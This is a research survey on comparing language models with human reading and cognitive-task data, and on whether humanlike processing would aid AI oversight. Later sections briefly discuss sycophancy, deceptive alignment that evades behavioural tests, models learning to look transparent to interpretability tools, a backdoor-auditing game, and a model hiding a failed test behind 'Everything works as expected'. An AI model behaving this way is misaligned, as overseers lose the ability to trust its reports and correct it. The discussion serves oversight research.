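Multiple realizability assumes that the behaviour is the same, but often it is only similar. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with published human data. In one task, the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places back. Some letters are lures, which match a nearby letter that is not two places back. Both people and models wrongly report a match more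 often for lures than for other letters, so a researcher who checked only the direction of the effect would call the models humanlike.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False matches on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Correct matches minus false matches on lures | 37 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy when a colour word and its colour label agree | 98% | 93% |
| Accuracy when they conflict | 93% | 56% |

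The last two rows come from a version of the Stroop task, in which the participant names a colour and ignores a word that may name a different one. People and models both do worse when the word and colour conflict, but the models gave the word they should have ignored in 38 per cent of conflicting trials, compared with 4 per cent for people. This gap mostly closed in models with at least 27 billion parameters, but the excess of false matches persisted. Surprisal shows a similar pattern on garden-path sentences, where it usually predicts a slowdown in the right place but of the wrong size.

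Hou and colleagues list limits that weaken the conclusion. Nobody gave the text versions to people. The models could see the earlier letters, which people had to remember, so part of each difference may come from the change of task. Only three of the 54 models reached a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent on the letter task, so some may not have understood what to do. All three write out their reasoning before answering, and they separated correct matches from lures better than people do. The results are good evidence that an effect in the same direction isn't enough to establish likeness, but weaker evidence about how larger or closed models would behave.

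A mismatch with human data also doesn't refute claims about a model's components. A model that reports too many matches in a 2-back letter task might still have an attention head that attends to exactly the letter two positions back, with its signal lost later in the network.

### What an informative test needs

The most useful tests compare two mechanisms on sentences where they predict different human responses. Words whose surprisal rises late in the network would allow such a test for resolution depth, because its two explanations make opposite predictions about slowdowns. Shah and colleagues warn that a model can fit well overall but fail on the few conditions designed to separate two theories, as surprisal did in the brain recordings. They also recommend comparing several models, including simple ones such as tables of word sequences, to find out what the more complex model adds.

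Researchers should choose the layer, the formula, the words and the direction of the effect before they see the human data. Li and Futrell's account of the N400 and P600, for example, would have been more convincing if the attention parameter had been fixed in advance. Psychologists began publicly registering their predictions after many published findings failed to replicate, and the practice would work just as well in this field.

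Researchers should run the same analysis on an untrained network of the same size. Without this comparison, a good fit may reflect only that the model produces many numbers that differ from word to word. *Dead Salmons* suggests further comparisons, such as a partly trained copy or a network with only one block of layers randomised. If the partly trained copy fits as well as the finished model, the fit doesn't require anything the model learned later.

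The last requirement is an intervention on the model that changes the fit in a predicted way. If an attention head finds the subjects of verbs, and this is why the model's surprisal matches readers at verbs, then removing the head should worsen the match at verbs that are far from their subjects but not elsewhere. The overall fit is a poor guide because large models predict rare words too well to match readers, so untargeted damage might improve the fit by making a model worse at predicting names. Researchers should therefore compare the head with other heads whose removal raises perplexity by the same amount.

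If the experiment succeeds, the head contributes to the part of the model's output that resembles human reading, but people may not have anything like it. Hu and colleagues argue in their paper on mechanistic inference that a mechanism found in a model is a source of hypotheses about the world beyond the model, and that those hypotheses need independent evidence. For instance, the head might pick the wrong noun in a construction that no psycholinguist has tested, and an experimenter could then test whether readers make the same mistake.

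## What humanlike processing would mean for oversight

If researchers used tests like these to establish that a model processes sentences much as people do, the model would not obviously be easier to oversee. Oversight here means people's ability to understand what a model does, predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

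Humanlike processing could narrow this gap because overseers could name what they find inside a model using words people already have for many of their own concepts. They could also use psycholinguistics to anticipate where the model is likely to make mistakes. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent, "While the script updates the database must stay offline." Readers tend to think at first that the script updates the database, and Ding found that such an abandoned reading can still influence what a language model writes later. An engineer who knows this can check whether the agent goes on to treat the database as the thing to update.

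Researchers can predict mistakes this way as long as the model and people have trouble with the same sentences, which can be established from behaviour. Naming the model's internal concepts is harder to justify, because those concepts would have to be similar to people's.

### Olah's conjecture

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports a conjecture by Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks and at the time led a team at OpenAI. Olah expected models to become harder to interpret as they improve, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Better networks have clearer concepts, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.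 He expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which models would move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

If Olah is right, models have humanlike concepts only for a while, and the most capable models, which most need oversight, will no longer have them. Hubinger replied that the final decline may only reflect the limits of an unaided person, and that an overseer with AI assistance might still understand the models. But that overseer would have to trust the AI's account of concepts that no person had grasped.

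The early part of the curve may not apply to language models. A later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who doubts that it does because single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. Olah replied that the curve was a vague intuition, drawn for a talk in about 2017. He suggested other explanations for the pattern in image models, including that weaker models may overfit their training data and may store more features in superposition, meaning that several features share the same neurons.

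Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured interpretability by asking people to predict what individual units in nine image networks respond to. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. With photographs as the examples, they were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did slightly worse on the newest networks than on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Networks whose decisions more closely resembled people's were no easier to interpret.

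This is the most direct evidence against expecting a model that behaves like a human to have interpretable parts. But it covers only single units in image networks, and features spread over many units might behave differently. The results also don't test Olah's comparison with AlexNet, because the oldest network in the study was GoogLeNet, which came after AlexNet.

Representational alignment, the agreement between the internal representations of two systems, is closer to what overseers need than agreement in decisions. For language models, the trend in alignment depends on which human data are used. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to follow requests, has had opposite effects on the fit to brain data and to reading behaviour. Even close agreement might not give overseers names for the model's concepts, just as two wine tasters can agree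 on which wines are alike without having a word for what the wines share.

### Concepts without words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that using familiar words for a machine's concepts hides the difference. In 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages researchers to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

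Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words for concepts that people and models don't share. They reject the idea that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, arguing that the gap may have seemed to narrow as models approached human ability but will widen as models surpass it. They cite Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some such concepts, but all four grandmasters had won world titles, and most overseers won't have comparable expertise in the model's subject.

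*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach a language model new words by adding a token to its vocabulary for each word and training only that token's vector. The researchers trained one such word to produce single-sentence answers in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, then asked the model what the word meant. Among the synonyms Gemma listed was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't expect it to mean "brief".

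They also tested the models' explanations by using them in place of the new words. On average across seven concepts, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. Longer English descriptions closed 83 per cent, and the best single synonyms closed only 39 per cent. Existing vocabulary works better than the earlier paper's title suggests, as long as the description can be long. But a description that controls the output may still be wrong about what happens inside the model.

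Comparing surprisal with reading times probably wouldn't have revealed the unusual effect of "lack", because a model can assign the word an ordinary probability in a news article and still respond to it strangely in a request.

### Humanlike faults

Even if overseers could name all of a model's concepts, the model might not be safe, because people deceive, flatter and make mistakes, and a humanlike model might do the same. For example, it might learn from human text to tell people what they want to hear.

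The best reply is that human faults are familiar, and researchers have ways to measure them. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, applied a model of human politeness to language models. Suppose a friend's cake deserves one star out of five. Calling it "amazing" would be kind, and calling it "terrible" would be informative. "Not amazing" hints at the truth while sparing the friend's feelings. The politeness model gives each phrase $u$ a total value of

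$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}(u),$$

where the three terms measure how informative the phrase is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Phrases with higher values are more likely choices, so researchers can estimate the weights $\omega$ from repeated answers.

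Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weight the models put on each goal in the expected direction, and did so more than they do in people. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. The researchers also report that the method can help diagnose sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth.

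This method shows how studying people can help overseers, but it doesn't depend on humanlike processing. The weights summarise choices among eight phrases, and a model could make those choices by any mechanism. The method would also miss a model that was honest about cakes but flattering about business plans. Resemblance to people could even make overseers careless, if they assume that a model with familiar habits must also have familiar limits. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

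### Rare computations

Overseers worry most about behaviour that is rare and has serious consequences, while a corpus study averages over thousands of ordinary words. Suppose surprisal improves the prediction of reading times by 0.012 nats per word in a corpus of 100,000 words. Now suppose that an unusual mechanism becomes active at ten of those words and makes the fit there terrible, with a loss of 1 nat at each. The average gain falls by

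$$\frac{10 \times 1.012}{100{,}000} \approx 0.0001 \text{ nats},$$

or less than 1 per cent. Nobody would notice. If the corpus doesn't contain whatever activates the mechanism, the average doesn't change at all.

Psycholinguists wrote garden-path sentences that exposed failures that tests on corpora had missed, and overseers could do the same with ambiguous instructions. But the psycholinguists knew which construction they were looking for, whereas overseers often won't know what triggers a harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural safety measures don't reliably catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. Comparing a model with human reading times is also a behavioural test, so it has the same weakness.

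### Training a model to match readers

Could developers make models easier to inspect by training them on human reading data? Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, trained three sizes of GPT-2 to fit gaze durations. Let $t_n$ be the time that readers spent on word $n$, and $x_n$ a list of predictors containing the word's length, its frequency and the model's surprisal. The training maximises

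$$J = -\min_\beta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (t_n - \beta \cdot x_n)^2 - \lambda D,$$

where $\beta$ contains the coefficients of the best regression on these predictors. $D$ is the relative entropy between the original model's predictions and the new ones, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training discourages change.

With $\lambda = 0$, the fit gain rose by 16 to 81 per cent when the training and test words came from the same corpus, and by 2 to 37 per cent when they came from different ones. These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers checked the test data every 50 steps and reported the best result. The trained models predicted text less well and usually scored slightly lower on the BLiMP grammar test. Some also became repetitive. After training on Provo, the share of distinct words in GPT-2 medium's writing fell from 84 to 68 per cent.

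Kiegeland and colleagues didn't measure whether the models became easier to inspect, and there's little reason to expect that they did. Their formula includes the model's surprisals but none of its internal activations, so training doesn't directly reward clearer activations. The fit to human data can even improve without any internal change. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that raising a model's temperature brings its probabilities closer to human data. This adjustment raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, without changing the model's hidden states. At $T = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

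A better approach might be to build a human limit into the network itself. Bu and colleagues tried several, including an attention window that lets each layer use only the current token and the few before it. If the window covers $N$ tokens and the network has $L$ layers, information can travel back at most $L(N-1)$ positions. With four layers and a window of five, the prediction after "delightful" can depend only on that token and the 16 before it, so an overseer could rule out any influence from earlier tokens. This guarantee comes from the network's design and doesn't depend on the fit to reading times, which the limits didn't significantly improve. When the researchers varied the strength of some limits during training, the networks fit reading times less well than those with constant limits, but some of them did better on grammar.

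Developers can also train for interpretability directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)* describes models of up to 8 billion parameters whose designers constrained the internal representations so that people could understand them. These models improved on four measures of interpretability as training compute increased over three orders of magnitude. The measures come from the same paper, so it would be useful to test independently whether overseers find the models easier to predict and correct. Still, this approach targets the property that overseers want, whereas training on gaze durations would improve interpretability only as a side effect, if at all.

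If developers reward a model for looking transparent to their interpretability tools, it may learn to look transparent without being so, a danger Hubinger discusses. Training a model on human reading times creates a similar problem, because a good fit to those times is then no longer independent evidence that the model processes text as people do.

### Where a model predicts what readers can't

Inverse scaling, which researchers have found mainly in English and in open models, might help overseers decide where to look. Oh and Linzen attribute it to knowledge and memory that readers lack. They compared Llama 3 with 41 people who continued the same passage, and the model gave high probabilities to astronomers' names, including the correct one, Carrington. If a model gives a high probability to a word that its overseer finds unpredictable, the model may be using something the overseer doesn't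 know or has forgotten, and an inspection could start at that word.

The reading studies didn't test this idea, but it is easy to state precisely. For each word, calculate

$$g = \log_2 p_{\text{model}} - \log_2 p_{\text{reader}}.$$

If a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2 and a reader gives it 1/512, then $g$ is 8 bits. Nobody can observe the reader's probability, but the probability from an early training checkpoint of the same model could stand in for it, since Oh and Schuler found that most models fit reading times best at that stage.

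Most words with a high $g$ would be harmless, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace or the name of a minor character that the model has carried over from an earlier chapter. Some high values may not reflect extra knowledge. Oh and Linzen suspect that models concentrate their probability on one word where people spread theirs over several words of similar meaning.

The score would also miss some of the worst cases. A model that hides a failed test might write "Everything works as expected", and a reader could predict each of those words quite well. Suppose one word in 100,000 involves a computation worth inspecting, and a high $g$ picks out half of these words and 5 per cent of the others. An inspector who looks only at high values improves the odds tenfold, but still has to check about 10,000 words to find each one worth inspecting.

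Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that could test the idea. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another tries to find the alteration with interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. In a version for language models, half of the auditors could start from passages with a high $g$, and the other half from passages with a low $g$ but equally rare words. If both groups found the alterations equally often, the score would be useless for finding them. The score would probably help most when the alteration gave the model new facts, and least when it changed what the model did with common knowledge.

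### Reading data and direct tests

The table separates what reading data could contribute to an overseer's work from what the overseer would have to test on the model.

| Overseer's question | Contribution of reading data | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Which instructions might the model misread? | sentences that people misread | give the model those sentences and check what it does |
| What does this feature represent? | possible labels, such as "subject" or "end of clause" | try the label on new texts, then change the feature |
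| Does a prediction depend on a fact that the overseer lacks? | words that slow readers down but have low surprisal | remove the fact from the model and see whether the prediction changes |
| Does the model have a rare harmful behaviour? | almost none, unless the texts happen to trigger it | search for triggers and inspect the internals |
| Will a correction cause other problems? | none | run the corrected model on other tasks |

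Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their internals is becoming more valuable. Suppose a model answers "the Danube" when someone asks which river runs through the capital of Hungary. Human reading times for the question can't reveal whether the model worked out "Budapest" first. An overseer could look for "Budapest" in the hidden states, replace that part with its counterpart from the same question about France, and see whether the answer changes to "the Seine".
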